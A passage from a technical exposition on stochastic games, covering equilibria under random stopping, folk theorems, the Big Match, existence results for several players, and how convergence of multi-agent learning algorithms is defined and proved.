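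Neither player invests in state 1, so a stationary policy is determined by the probability of investing in state 0. Let $p$ be this probability for the first player and $q$ for the second, and let $D = V(1)-V(0)$ be the first player's advantage from being in state 1 rather than state 0. Investing lowers the first player's immediate payoff by 1/2 and raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 1/3, which is worth $\gamma D/3$. Investing is therefore better when $\gamma D > 3/2$.

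The size of $D$ depends on both policies. The first player's values satisfy

$$V(1) = 1 + \gamma\left[V(0) + \tfrac34 D\right], \qquad V(0) = -\tfrac{p}{2} + \gamma\left[V(0) + \tfrac{p+q}{3} D\right].$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$D\left(1 - \tfrac34\gamma + \tfrac{p+q}{3}\gamma\right) = 1 + \tfrac{p}{2}.$$

With this value of $D$, the condition $\gamma D > 3/2$ becomes

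$$\gamma + \tfrac{\gamma p}{2} > \tfrac32 - \tfrac{9\gamma}{8} + \tfrac{\gamma p}{2} + \tfrac{\gamma q}{2}.$$

The terms in $p$ cancel, so a player's own plans for later visits to state 0 do not affect the decision. What remains is

$$q < \frac{17}{4} - \frac{3}{\gamma}.$$

A player invests if the other player's probability of investing is below this threshold, and holds back if it is above.

| $\zeta$ | $\gamma$ | Mean steps per episode | Threshold for $q$ | Stationary equilibria in state 0 |
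|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | −0.75 | Nobody invests |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 | One player invests (two equilibria), or each invests with probability 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.917 | One player invests (two equilibria), or each invests with probability 0.917 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 | 1.092 | Both invest |

The threshold passes 0 at $\gamma = 12/17 \approx 0.706$ and 1 at $\gamma = 12/13 \approx 0.923$. These correspond to mean episode lengths of 3.4 and 13 steps. Below the lower value, an episode is too short to repay even a lone investor. Between the two, investing pays only if the other player is unlikely to do it, so there are three stationary equilibria. Above the upper value, investing pays whatever the other player does. (At exactly 12/17 or 12/13, players can be indifferent, and there is a continuum of equilibria.)

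D'Andrea and Light use $\gamma = 0.8$, where the threshold is 1/2. They note that correlation makes no difference here, because payoffs and transitions depend only on each player's own probability of investing. A coin toss that picks one investor at each visit to state 0 makes each player invest with probability 1/2, so it is a coarse correlated equilibrium only when $\gamma = 0.8$.

Under the long-run average, both players invest. If they do, play moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability 2/3 and back with probability 1/4, so it spends $8/11$ of its steps in state 1. Each player earns

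$$\frac{8}{11} - \frac12\cdot\frac{3}{11} = \frac{13}{22} \approx 0.591.$$

A player who stops investing saves the cost, but the share of steps in state 1 falls to $4/7$, so the average payoff is only 0.571. Against a player who never invests, investing yields $5/14 \approx 0.357$ and not investing yields 0.

Suppose a designer uses $\zeta = 0.1$ to train two players who will interact indefinitely. They may settle on an equilibrium in which only one invests. Once play runs without stops, the investor earns 0.357 per step and the other player earns 0.571, although each would earn more if both invested. Training with $\zeta = 0.4$ could leave them with an average payoff of 0.

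The upper threshold matters less if the players ignore small gains. At $\zeta = 0.1$, a player who holds back while the other invests expects 4.80 per episode from state 0, against 4.73 for investing too. Joint investment is therefore a 0.1-equilibrium when payoffs are measured as episode totals. At $\zeta = 0.2$, the gain from holding back is larger, since the player expects 2.00 instead of 1.79.

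### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The investment thresholds are for stationary policies. Players who remember the past can sustain more, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a lone defector in that game now earns 5 instead of 4, the other payoffs stay at 3, 1 and 0, and play stops with probability $\zeta$ after each round.

Let each player again cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. Continued cooperation is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, so cooperation is an equilibrium if

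$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which simplifies to $\gamma \ge 1/2$. An expected length of two rounds is enough.

If the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is last, they cannot sustain cooperation in an exact equilibrium, even over a hundred rounds. Both defect in the last round because no later round depends on what they do. Since they will defect then regardless of what happened before, they also have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. A cap on the length has the same effect. If play stops at random but always ends by round 1,000, players who reach round 1,000 know it is the last and defect, so the same argument rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

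Many learning experiments cap their episodes, but this doesn't necessarily rule out cooperation in practice, because the unravelling depends on very small gains. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a cap of 100 rounds, the best deviation from the cooperative policies is to defect in round 100. This gains 2 points, but play gets that far with probability $0.9^{99}$, so the expected gain is about 0.00006 out of a total of 30. The cooperative profile is therefore still an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for very small $\varepsilon$. Capping a long episode can remove an exact equilibrium even though it barely changes the payoffs of any profile.

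Players using stationary policies cannot make the threat. The game has one state, so a stationary policy is a fixed probability of cooperating. That probability does not depend on what the other player does, and defecting earns more in every round. So for every $\zeta$, the only stationary equilibrium is for both players to defect.

The remedy is to record past actions in the state by splitting the single state into "clean", where nobody has defected yet, and "broken", where someone has. The policy "cooperate in clean, defect in broken" is now stationary, and for $\gamma \ge 1/2$ it is an equilibrium when both players use it. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. However, the larger game is no longer ergodic, because play can never leave broken, and under the cooperative profile it never leaves clean either.

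Memory also helps in the investment game at $\zeta = 0.2$, where joint investment is not a stationary equilibrium. Let both players invest in state 0 until one of them fails to. From then on, the player who failed invests alone in state 0, which is one of the three stationary equilibria. A lone investor expects 0.5 from state 0 and 2.75 from state 1. If a player holds back once while the other invests, play reaches state 1 with probability 1/3, so the deviation is worth

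$$0.8\left(\tfrac23\cdot 0.5 + \tfrac13\cdot 2.75\right) = 1.$$

Continuing to invest is worth 1.79, so the threat of punishment works. The threat is also credible, because neither player would gain by abandoning the punishment once it had started.

### The folk theorem for stochastic games

Folk theorems generalise these constructions. For ordinary repeated games, they show that patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs, provided each player gets more than the others could force on them. In a stochastic game, a punishment also affects the state, and some states may offer more scope for punishment than others. Dutta's folk theorem for stochastic games (1995) has three conditions:

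- The set of feasible long-run average payoffs does not depend on the starting state.
- Each player's minmax, here the lowest long-run average to which the others can hold that player, does not depend on the starting state.
- The set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players, so that it is possible to reward or punish one player without treating another in the same way.

If the conditions hold and a feasible list of average payoffs gives every player strictly more than their minmax, then for $\gamma$ close enough to 1 there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium whose payoffs per step are as close to that list as desired. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player gains by deviating after any history, including one in which someone has already deviated. How close $\gamma$ has to be to 1 depends on the payoffs.

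The investment game meets all three conditions. The harshest punishment is never to invest, and the punished player can respond by investing alone, so the minmax is $5/14 \approx 0.357$ from either state. For small $\zeta$, any feasible pair of average payoffs is therefore an equilibrium payoff if both payoffs exceed 0.357, including about 0.4 each. The only stationary equilibrium gives 0.591 each, so for small $\zeta$ the game has a unique equilibrium only if players are restricted to stationary policies.

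### The Big Match as stopping becomes rare

Letting $\zeta$ go to 0 causes no problems in the prisoner's dilemma or the investment game, but it does in the Big Match. In that game, player 1 can wait or commit. Waiting earns player 1 a payoff of 1 when player 2 goes right and 0 when player 2 goes left. Committing fixes the payoff permanently, at 1 if player 2 goes left at that moment and at 0 if player 2 goes right.

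To put the values on a per-step scale, use the reading in which only the last step before the stop pays. Let player 1 commit with probability $x$ at every step. At each step three things can happen: player 1 commits, or waits and sees play stop, or waits and faces the same situation again. Player 1 therefore commits before the stop with probability

$$\frac{x}{x+(1-x)\zeta}.$$

If player 2 always goes left, the last step pays 1 exactly when player 1 has committed. If player 2 always goes right, it pays 1 exactly when player 1 has not. To make the worse of the two as good as possible, player 1 sets $x = (1-x)\zeta$, and so

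$$x = \frac{\zeta}{1+\zeta}.$$

Player 1 is now equally likely to commit or not commit before the stop, and so secures 1/2. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every step. The value is therefore 1/2 for every $\zeta$, and *Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) gives the same pair of optimal policies.

The value does not depend on $\zeta$, but player 1's optimal policy does. For example, player 1 could use $x = 1/101$, which is optimal for $\zeta = 0.01$, with other stopping probabilities.

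| Actual $\zeta$ | Mean steps | Player 2 always left | Player 2 always right | Guaranteed to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The policy commits far too soon in episodes ten times longer than those it was designed for, and far too late in episodes ten times shorter. As $\zeta$ goes to 0, its guarantee falls to 0, as it does for any fixed $x$ above 0. The optimal $x$ also tends to 0, but never committing also guarantees only 0. Sorin notes that, in general, a limit of optimal policies need not be optimal.

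The rate at which payoff accumulates under optimal play does settle down. Let $t$ be the share of the total weight already used, so that it runs from 0 to 1. For small $\zeta$, player 1 is still waiting at time $t$ with probability close to $1-t$, yet the expected payoff accumulates at a steady rate of 1/2. Oliu-Barton and Ziliotto proved that in every finite zero-sum stochastic game, as $\zeta$ goes to 0, the expected payoff accumulated by time $t$ under optimal play approaches a share $t$ of the value.

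### Using the past to choose when to commit

To use Blackwell and Ferguson's counting policy, player 1 fixes a number $M$ and keeps track of

$$k = M + 1 + (\text{rights so far}) - (\text{lefts so far}).$$

At each step, player 1 commits with probability $1/k^2$. Once the lefts lead by $M$, $k$ equals 1 and player 1 commits for certain.

A short calculation shows why this works. While player 1 is waiting, give the position a score of $g(k) = \frac12\left(1-\frac1k\right)$. Replace the score by 1 if player 1 commits against a left and by 0 if player 1 commits against a right. For $k \ge 2$, the expected score after the next step is

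$$\frac{1}{k^2} + \left(1-\frac{1}{k^2}\right)g(k-1) = g(k) \quad \text{after a left},$$

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k^2}\right)g(k+1) = g(k) \quad \text{after a right}.$$

Player 2 cannot change the expected score either way. At $k = 1$ the score is 0 and cannot fall further. The expected score therefore never drops below its starting value,

$$g(M+1) = \frac{M}{2(M+1)}.$$

Since $g$ is always less than 1/2, the chance of having committed against a left, plus half the chance of still waiting, is at least this large at every step. A player who is still waiting has seen at most $M$ more lefts than rights, so has earned close to 1/2 per step or better. Putting these together, player 1's expected average over $n$ steps is at least

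$$\frac{M}{2(M+1)} - \frac{M}{2n}.$$

A large $M$ brings the first term close to 1/2, and a long game makes the second small. The policy does not depend on $n$, so the same policy works for every long game. The bound also applies to the long-run average.

The bound also carries over to random stopping. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, notes that any scoring rule whose weights never increase and sum to one is a mixture of averages over the first $n$ steps. When the stopping probability $\zeta$ is constant, the $n$-step average has weight $n\zeta^2(1-\zeta)^{n-1}$ in the mixture, and the last term of the bound becomes $M\zeta/2$. With $M = 9$, player 1 is guaranteed at least 0.405 at $\zeta = 0.01$, 0.445 at $\zeta = 0.001$ and 0.449 at $\zeta = 0.0001$. The fixed policy in the table guaranteed 0.5, 0.091 and 0.010 at the same values of $\zeta$.

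### What Mertens and Neyman proved

For years it was unclear whether every finite zero-sum stochastic game has a value when play never ends. The games known to have one included irreducible games, games in which the players take turns, and, after Kohlberg's 1974 work, games with only one state that play can leave. Bewley and Kohlberg showed in 1976 that the discounted values always converge as $\zeta$ goes to 0, but this did not settle the question, because the players might have needed a different policy for each $\zeta$.

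In 1981, Mertens and Neyman proved that all these games have a uniform value, equal to the limit of the discounted values scaled to one step. For each $\varepsilon > 0$, the policies that secure this value to within $\varepsilon$ in long games also do so under the long-run average, from every starting state. These policies are also nearly optimal for every sufficiently small $\zeta$.

The policy works like a player who keeps changing their mind about how soon the game will end. As Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, outline it, player 1 keeps a running account $s$. Roughly, each payoff goes into the account, and the limit value of the current state comes out, less a small allowance. The account never falls below a floor $M$. Player 1 then chooses an imaginary stopping probability

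$$\lambda = s^{-\beta}, \quad \text{with } \beta > 1,$$

and for a block of steps follows a stationary policy that would be optimal if $\lambda$ were the real stopping probability. At the end of the block, player 1 updates the account and chooses again.

After poor payoffs, $s$ is low and $\lambda$ is high, so player 1 acts as if little time remained. After good payoffs, player 1 can be more patient. Blackwell and Ferguson's rule fits this description because $1/k^2$ is the optimal chance of committing in the Big Match when the stopping probability is $1/(k^2-1)$. The hard part of the general proof is to show that these changes of horizon lose no more than the good payoffs gain, and that the account is rarely at its floor.

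Neyman extends the result to players who are unsure how to weight the future. He measures the distance between two scoring rules by the largest difference in the weight they give to any one step. In a finite zero-sum game, for every $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$ such that any set of rules within $\delta$ of each other has a single policy that is $\varepsilon$-optimal for all of them. The rules with a constant stopping probability $\zeta$ below $\delta$ form such a set, because each gives no step a weight greater than its $\zeta$. The shared policy may have to depend on history, even though a stationary policy is optimal for each single $\zeta$.

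History-dependent policies of this kind require a player to remember payoffs or opponents' actions, and most learning theorems allow only stationary policies. A game like the Big Match is therefore easier to handle with a small known $\zeta$ than with no stopping, provided the game really has that $\zeta$.

### What irreducibility adds

In an irreducible game, play from any start eventually enters the same set of recurring states, whatever deterministic stationary policies the players use. Hoffman and Karp showed in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* that in zero-sum irreducible games, both players have stationary policies that are optimal for the long-run average payoff.

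The investment game is not irreducible, because only state 0 recurs if nobody invests, though both states recur otherwise. It is still ergodic, since every stationary profile has one long-run distribution, and this is enough for stationary equilibria to persist as $\zeta$ goes to 0. In an ergodic game, the equation for the visit frequencies of the restarted game has exactly one solution even at $\zeta = 0$. The visit frequencies, and therefore the payoffs per step, are continuous in the policies and $\zeta$, including at $\zeta = 0$.

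Take a sequence of stopping probabilities that shrinks to 0, and a stationary equilibrium for each. Policies are lists of probabilities, so some subsequence of these equilibria converges to a limiting profile. If a player could gain by deviating from the limit under the long-run average, then by continuity the player would gain from the same deviation for small enough $\zeta$. That would contradict the choice of equilibria, so the limit is an equilibrium for the long-run average. The argument holds for any number of players and does not require the game to be zero-sum. Neyman traces the result for irreducible games with several players to Sobel (1971).

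The argument fails in the Big Match because the long-run visit frequencies are discontinuous at $x = 0$. Player 1 waits forever if $x = 0$ but eventually commits if $x$ is positive, however small, and the stages spent waiting then have no effect on the long-run average.

### More players, and payoffs that are not zero-sum

Every finite game with a positive stopping probability has a stationary equilibrium. Fink and Takahashi proved this independently in 1964 for discounted games, and *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) cites their result for any number of players and any discount factor. Without stopping or ergodicity, the counterpart of the value is a uniform equilibrium payoff. This is a list of payoffs, one for each player, such that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ a single strategy profile is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in all sufficiently long games and gives payoffs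 within $\varepsilon$ of the list.

Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player stochastic game, zero-sum or not, has a uniform equilibrium payoff. The equilibrium policies may need memory, for example to punish deviations. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) extends the two-player theory beyond average payoffs to scores that stay the same if one drops the first steps of play.

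With three players, even simple games can rule out stationary equilibria. *Uniform Equilibrium*, a survey chapter on games with more than two players, opens with an example from Flesch and colleagues. Three players sit in a circle, and at each step each of them continues or quits. Everyone gets 0 until someone quits, which fixes the payoffs forever:

- A player who quits alone gets 1, the next player in the circle gets 3, and the remaining player gets 0.
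- If two players quit together, the one who comes second in the circle gets 0 and the other two players get 1 each.
- If all three quit, everyone gets 0.

The game has no stationary equilibrium for the long-run average, not even an approximate one for small $\varepsilon$. But it has an equilibrium in which the players take turns. On their turn, a player quits with probability 1/2 while the others continue, and if nobody quits, the turn passes to the next player. The player whose turn it is expects a payoff of 1, the next player 2 and the last player 1. The player whose turn it is gets 1 by quitting and also expects 1 by continuing, since they then become the last player. The next player would expect 1/2 instead of 2 by quitting out of turn, and the last player expects 1 whether or not they quit, so nobody gains by deviating. The players need to know whose turn it is, which the state does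 not record.

It is still unknown whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Neyman called this a foundational open problem in July 2026.

The difficulty comes from the changing state. *Existence of equilibria in repeated games with long-run payoffs* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2022) proved that one-state games with finitely many actions have an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$ whenever the payoffs depend only on what happens in the long run, even with a countably infinite number of players. For games with several states, Solan (1999) settled the case where there are three players and play can leave only one of the states.

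Recent progress has also come from games with one such state. Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, cover games with any number of players in which payoffs are zero until play is absorbed and positive afterwards. They group the joint actions that keep play going, linking two if they differ in only one player's action. Their theorem applies if every group contains a joint action from which some players could end play together, but no smaller number of them could.

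In *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (November 2026) proved that every three-player stopping game in discrete time has an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$. In these games, each player chooses when to stop, and the payoffs depend on who stops first and when. They may also depend on random events that everyone observes. For more than three players, their proof requires those events to keep supplying enough randomness. A fair coin toss at every step, seen by all, would be enough, because the players can use the tosses to coordinate. The three-player result does not extend to continuous time, where a three-player stopping game may have no approximate equilibrium.

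Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite stochastic game has a uniform equilibrium payoff if a mediator can send the players private signals at each step. It is still open whether such a payoff always exists when players have no mediator and must randomise independently.

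## Stating what it means for the learners to converge

Learners change their policies as they play, and two theorems that they "converge to equilibrium" can guarantee very different things. Each theorem therefore needs to specify which quantity converges, to what, and in what sense.

### What a convergence claim has to fix

- The object: the policies in use, an average of past policies, or the distribution of play over the whole run.
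- The target: a stationary Nash equilibrium, a nonstationary one, or some form of correlated equilibrium.
- The yardstick: usually what a player could gain by deviating, either on average over the starting distribution or from the worst state.
- The clock: episodes or steps.
- The probability statement: a bound in expectation, a bound that holds with high probability at one chosen time or at all times together, or a limit that holds almost surely.

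Even in a game with one state, the players' average policies can converge while the policies they use in each round do not. In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If the players cycle through heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads, each player's average policy over each full cycle is half heads and half tails, which is the equilibrium. But in every round one of them could gain 2 by switching, so the duality gap of the policies in use never falls below 2.

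Last-iterate convergence rules this out. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) also uses a weaker notion, best-iterate convergence, which requires the duality gap to vanish only on average over the rounds. At most one round in ten can then have a gap more than ten times the average, but occasional bad rounds may never stop occurring.

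The starting distribution $\rho$ relates the two measures. Against stationary opponents, some best response is at least as good as the current policy from every state, so the gain from state $s$ is at most the average gain divided by $\rho(s)$. For example, if episodes start in $s$ with probability 0.01, an average gain of 0.02 allows a gain of up to 2 from $s$.

An error bound can change considerably when converted between episodes and steps. Suppose the error after $E$ episodes is $E^{-1/3}$. With $\zeta = 0.01$, a million steps make about 10,000 episodes, so the error is 0.046. Mistakenly using the number of steps for $E$ would give 0.01.

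Even if the gap is small with probability 0.99 at each step, it may still be large at ten steps in every thousand, in every run. Zhang bounds the gap at all steps simultaneously, with a single probability of failure. One of the earlier zero-sum results in Zhang's comparison bounds only the expected gap of the final policies.

| | Object | Target | Yardstick | Clock | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
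| Giannou and colleagues | Policies in use | Stationary Nash equilibria with a stability property | Distance from the equilibrium | Episodes | High, if learning starts nearby |
| Zhang | Policies in use | Stationary Nash equilibrium | Duality gap at the worst state | Steps | High, at all steps together |
| Cai and colleagues, games with no assumption on transitions | Policies in use at the states visited | Equilibrium play at those states | Gain at the current step, if equilibrium play follows | Steps | High |
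| D'Andrea and Light | Distribution of states and policy profiles | A form of correlated equilibrium | Gain at the current step, if the current policies follow | Steps or episodes | Almost sure limit, rates in expectation |

### Averaging past policies or drawing one of them

"The average of past policies" can mean two things when a game has several states. For example, a player might choose left or right, move to a state that records the choice, and then choose again. The payoff is 1 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the player used "always left" in half of the past episodes and "always right" in the other half.

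One way to combine these policies is to toss a coin before each episode to choose one, then follow it throughout. This earns 1 every time. Another is to average their action probabilities in each state, which gives a policy that plays left with probability 1/2 in every state and earns 1/2 on average.

In a one-shot game the two methods give the same expected payoff, because the payoff is linear in a player's own action probabilities. In this game the payoff is $pu + (1-p)(1-w)$, where $p$ is the probability of left at the start, and $u$ and $w$ are the probabilities of left after left and after right. This is not linear in the three probabilities together, so the two methods can give different payoffs. A formula such as $\bar\pi_n = \frac1n\sum_k \pi_k$, which Giannou and colleagues use to summarise an earlier result for zero-sum games, does not by itself specify which kind of average is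 meant.

Weighting past policies by their visits removes the loss in this example. Only "always left" ever reached the state after left, so it gets all the weight there, and the averaged policy again earns 1. This works more generally. Let a lottery pick profile $\pi^k$ with probability $\nu_k$ before each episode, and let $d_k$ be the visit frequencies of $\pi^k$. In each state $s$, average the joint action probabilities with weights proportional to $\nu_k d_k(s)$, and call the result $\sigma$. Adding up the equations $d_k = \gamma d_k P_{\pi^k} + (1-\gamma)\rho$ with weights $\nu_k$ gives

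$$\bar d = \gamma\, \bar d P_\sigma + (1-\gamma)\rho, \qquad \bar d = \sum_k \nu_k d_k.$$

This is the equation for the visit frequencies under $\sigma$, and it has only one solution. So $\sigma$ matches the lottery in how often it visits each state and in each player's expected total from $\rho$.

The equality holds only while every player complies. A player who deviates changes how often play reaches each state under each $\pi^k$, so the equality no longer holds with the old weights. An equilibrium in lotteries over profiles therefore need not remain an equilibrium after averaging.

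Drawing a past policy once per episode also requires the task to have episodes. If the left-right task repeats forever without resets, redrawing at every step reproduces the state-by-state average and earns 1/2. Drawing only once commits the whole run to a single past policy, which may be a poor one. This task has an obvious time to redraw, when play returns to the first choice, but most continuing games don't.

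### The value of a policy that is about to change

When the players freeze their policies for an episode, the value $V_i(\pi;\rho)$ is the mean of the total that player $i$ actually receives in that episode. Averaging this total over enough repeated episodes with the same policies would estimate the value to any desired accuracy.

On a continuing run with an update after every step, $V_i(\pi_t;s_t)$ is what player $i$ would earn if everyone stopped learning at step $t$. Because the players keep learning, player $i$ never actually earns this value over any stretch of the run. Zhang's duality gap is hypothetical in the same way, because it treats the policies used at step $t$ as if both players would keep them forever.

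The hypothetical future is close to the real one if the policies change slowly enough. Let payoffs lie between 0 and $M$, and let the profile move by at most $\delta$ per step, adding up absolute changes in probability over all players and states. After $k$ steps it has moved by at most $k\delta$, and a unit of movement changes the value of an action choice by at most $M/(1-\gamma)$. The real discounted future therefore differs from $V_i(\pi_t;s_t)$ by at most

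$$\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\sum_{k=0}^\infty \gamma^k k\delta = \frac{M\delta\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $M = 1$, totals can reach 100. For this bound to guarantee a difference below 1, $\delta$ must be about one millionth. The bound is crude, but it explains why learning rules for continuing play have to slow down.

Regret is harder to define. In a one-shot game, a learner's regret is how much more the best fixed action would have earned than the actions it played. The natural extension to stochastic games compares the run with the best fixed policy. But a different policy would have led to different states and given the other players different data to learn from, which would have changed their later policies. The record of the run therefore does not show how well that policy would have done. D'Andrea and Light know of no proof that independent learners can keep this kind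 of regret small in a general stochastic game played as one continuing run with partial feedback.

### Path convergence

The worst-state measure is too strict for games with states that play hardly ever reaches. If reaching a state requires winning 50 coin tosses in a row under every policy, the learners can't learn what to do there in any realistic amount of play. Cai and colleagues therefore judge the policies only at the states that the run visits, a notion they call path convergence.

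Their setting is a discounted zero-sum game on a single run, in which neither player sees the other's actions. Let $Q^*_s$ be the matrix of player 1's discounted totals from state $s$, for each pair of current actions, if both play an equilibrium from the next step on. Path convergence means that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \left[\max_{x'}\, x'^{\top} Q^*_{s_t}\, y_t(s_t) - \min_{y'}\, x_t(s_t)^{\top} Q^*_{s_t}\, y'\right] \to 0,$$

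where $x_t(s_t)$ and $y_t(s_t)$ are the action probabilities in use at the current state. A state that the run visits once contributes one term and then drops out of the average.

Their algorithm needs no assumption about the transitions. At each state, a player runs a learning rule for repeated one-shot games, with an entropy term that keeps the policy from becoming too extreme too soon. A bonus encourages players to visit little-explored states. For every accuracy $u$, the bracket exceeds $u$ on at most about $C/u^9$ of the first $T$ steps, where $C$ depends on the game and only logarithmically on $T$. The average is then at most about $u + C/(u^9T)$, up to a constant for the size of the payoffs, and choosing $u$ near $T^{-1/10}$ balances the two terms. Because $C$ contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-16}$, which is $10^{32}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem establishes convergence but doesn't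 give a useful estimate of how long the algorithm must run.

If play restarts from $\rho$ with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, path convergence makes the players' average total payoff per episode approach the value of the game, $V^*(\rho)$. When the bracket at step $t$ is at most $g_t$, $x_t^\top Q^*_{s_t} y_t$ lies within $g_t$ of the equilibrium value $V^*(s_t)$. It also equals the expected current payoff plus $\gamma$ times the expected $V^*$ of the next state. Summing these equations over an episode cancels every $V^*$ except the one at the start.

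Path convergence does not test what the players do after a deviation. Suppose equilibrium play avoids some state $z$, and player 2's policy there is so bad that player 1 could gain by going to $z$. $Q^*$ gives $z$ the value it would have if player 2 responded well, so it does not reflect this gain. A run that never enters $z$ can therefore have path convergence while player 2 remains exploitable.

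Replacing $Q^*$ with the values against the opponent's actual policy gives a stronger condition. Cai and colleagues also propose a last-iterate version for episodes, in which the expected duality gap over $\rho$ goes to zero for the policies in use at the start of each episode. In 2023 they knew of no algorithm that guarantees this without further assumptions on the transitions, even for a single learner.

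### A regret for one step at a time

In general-sum games, D'Andrea and Light avoid the question of how others would have learned by letting a player deviate for one step only. Let $Q_i^\pi(s,b)$ be player $i$'s expected discounted total from state $s$ if player $i$ takes action $b$ now, the others follow $\pi$ now, and everyone follows $\pi$ afterwards. The gain from $b$ is

$$A_i(\pi;s,b) = Q_i^\pi(s,b) - V_i(\pi;s).$$

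Their adaptive Markov coarse regret, or AMCR, adds up these gains over all visits to a state and picks the best fixed action in hindsight:

$$G_T = \frac1T \sum_s \sum_i \max\left\{0,\; \max_b \sum_{t\le T:\, s_t=s} A_i(\pi_t;s,b)\right\}.$$

The terms for each visit use the policies at that moment, both for the other players' current actions and for everything that follows, so every term is well defined without specifying how the other players would have responded.

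Learners can have small regret even if their policies never settle. One example is the investment game with $\gamma = 0.8$, when episodes start in state 0 and neither player invests in state 1. In odd episodes, player 1 invests in state 0 with probability 2/3 and player 2 never does, and in even episodes they swap. By investing for certain in state 0, player 1 would gain $1/26$ per visit to that state in odd episodes and lose $1/26$ per visit in even ones. Both kinds of episode visit state 0 equally often on average, so the gains and losses cancel in the long run. Never investing would lose $1/13$ per visit in odd episodes and change nothing in even ones. Neither player has any regret in the limit, even though the two profiles are not equilibria.

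To keep AMCR small, a learner needs to run a no-regret rule in each state, one whose average regret against its own estimated scores goes to zero. It also needs to estimate the action values of the current profile accurately. If the estimates at step $t$ are off by at most $e_t$, each estimated gain is off by at most $2e_t$, because it is a difference of two averages. Adding these errors over $N$ players and averaging over $T$ steps shows that $G_T$ differs from the total estimated regret per step by at most $\frac{2N}{T}\sum_t e_t$.

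### Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium

The corresponding equilibrium is a joint distribution of states and stationary policy profiles. A lottery $\nu$ first picks a profile $\pi$. The state then comes from that profile's visit frequencies $d_\pi$. The players see the state but not the profile, and each can either let the profile choose their action or commit to a fixed action $b$. From the next step on, everyone follows $\pi$ in either case. The distribution is a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium (MBCCE) if no such commitment pays:

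$$\int d_\pi(s)\, A_i(\pi;s,b)\, \nu(d\pi) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } i, s \text{ and } b.$$

The frequencies $d_\pi$ depend on whether play is continuing or divided into episodes. In continuing play, they satisfy $d_\pi = d_\pi P_\pi$. If play under $\pi$ can end up in several separate groups of states, this equation has many solutions, and the definition allows any of them. With episodes and a constant stopping probability, $d_\pi$ is the long-run distribution of the restarted game.

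These frequencies affect what a player can infer from the state. Suppose the lottery picks "nobody invests" and "both invest in state 0" equally often. In continuing play, all steps are in state 0 under the first profile and $3/11$ are under the second, so a player in state 0 should assign the first profile probability $11/14$ (about 0.79). In episodes that start in state 0 with $\gamma=0.8$, the second profile's share is $3/7$ and the probability is 0.7. In both settings, committing to invest gains $1/6$ if nobody was going to invest and changes nothing otherwise, so the lottery is not an equilibrium.

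In a one-state game, an MBCCE reduces to a coarse correlated equilibrium. If $\nu$ puts all its weight on one profile that visits every state, that profile is a stationary Nash equilibrium from every state. So the policies' limit is a Nash equilibrium if AMCR vanishes, the policies converge, and every state keeps a positive share of the steps.

If the policies do not converge, D'Andrea and Light's result applies to the empirical distribution of the pairs $(s_t,\pi_t)$. They show that AMCR vanishes exactly when every limit point of this distribution is an MBCCE. The distribution may keep moving between several limit points. In the alternating episodes above, it converges and puts half its weight on each of the two profiles, with the states weighted by how often each profile visits them.

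For this to work, the recorded states must have the right frequencies. They do in episodes, because the players choose their profile before the starting state is drawn and then keep it. In continuing play, the policies must move less and less on average, although their total movement may be infinite. In D'Andrea and Light's example of what could otherwise go wrong, the next state is a fair coin toss whatever the players do, and all payoffs are zero. If the learners switch to one profile whenever they see heads and another whenever they see tails, they have no regret, but each profile is recorded with only one of the two states instead of half the time with each.

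### Two learning algorithms

D'Andrea and Light prove that AMCR vanishes for two standard kinds of algorithm, one for each way of gathering data.

| | Actor–critic | Projected policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One continuing run | Episodes with a constant stopping probability |
| Policies change | At every step, in the current state | Only between episodes |
| Each player observes | States, everyone's actions, own payoffs | States, own actions, own payoffs |
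| Condition on the game | Uniformly random play can get from any state to any other | None, beyond finiteness |
| Bound on expected AMCR | Order $T^{-r}$ after $T$ steps, for $r < 1/(2N(d+1)+4)$ | Order $E^{-1/3}$ after $E$ episodes |

In the actor–critic algorithm, each player keeps a table $Q_i(s,a)$ with an entry for every joint action, and a table $V_i(s)$. After the players take actions $a$ in state $s$ and see the next state $s'$, player $i$ makes two small corrections:

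$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\big(r_i + \gamma V_i(s')\big),$$
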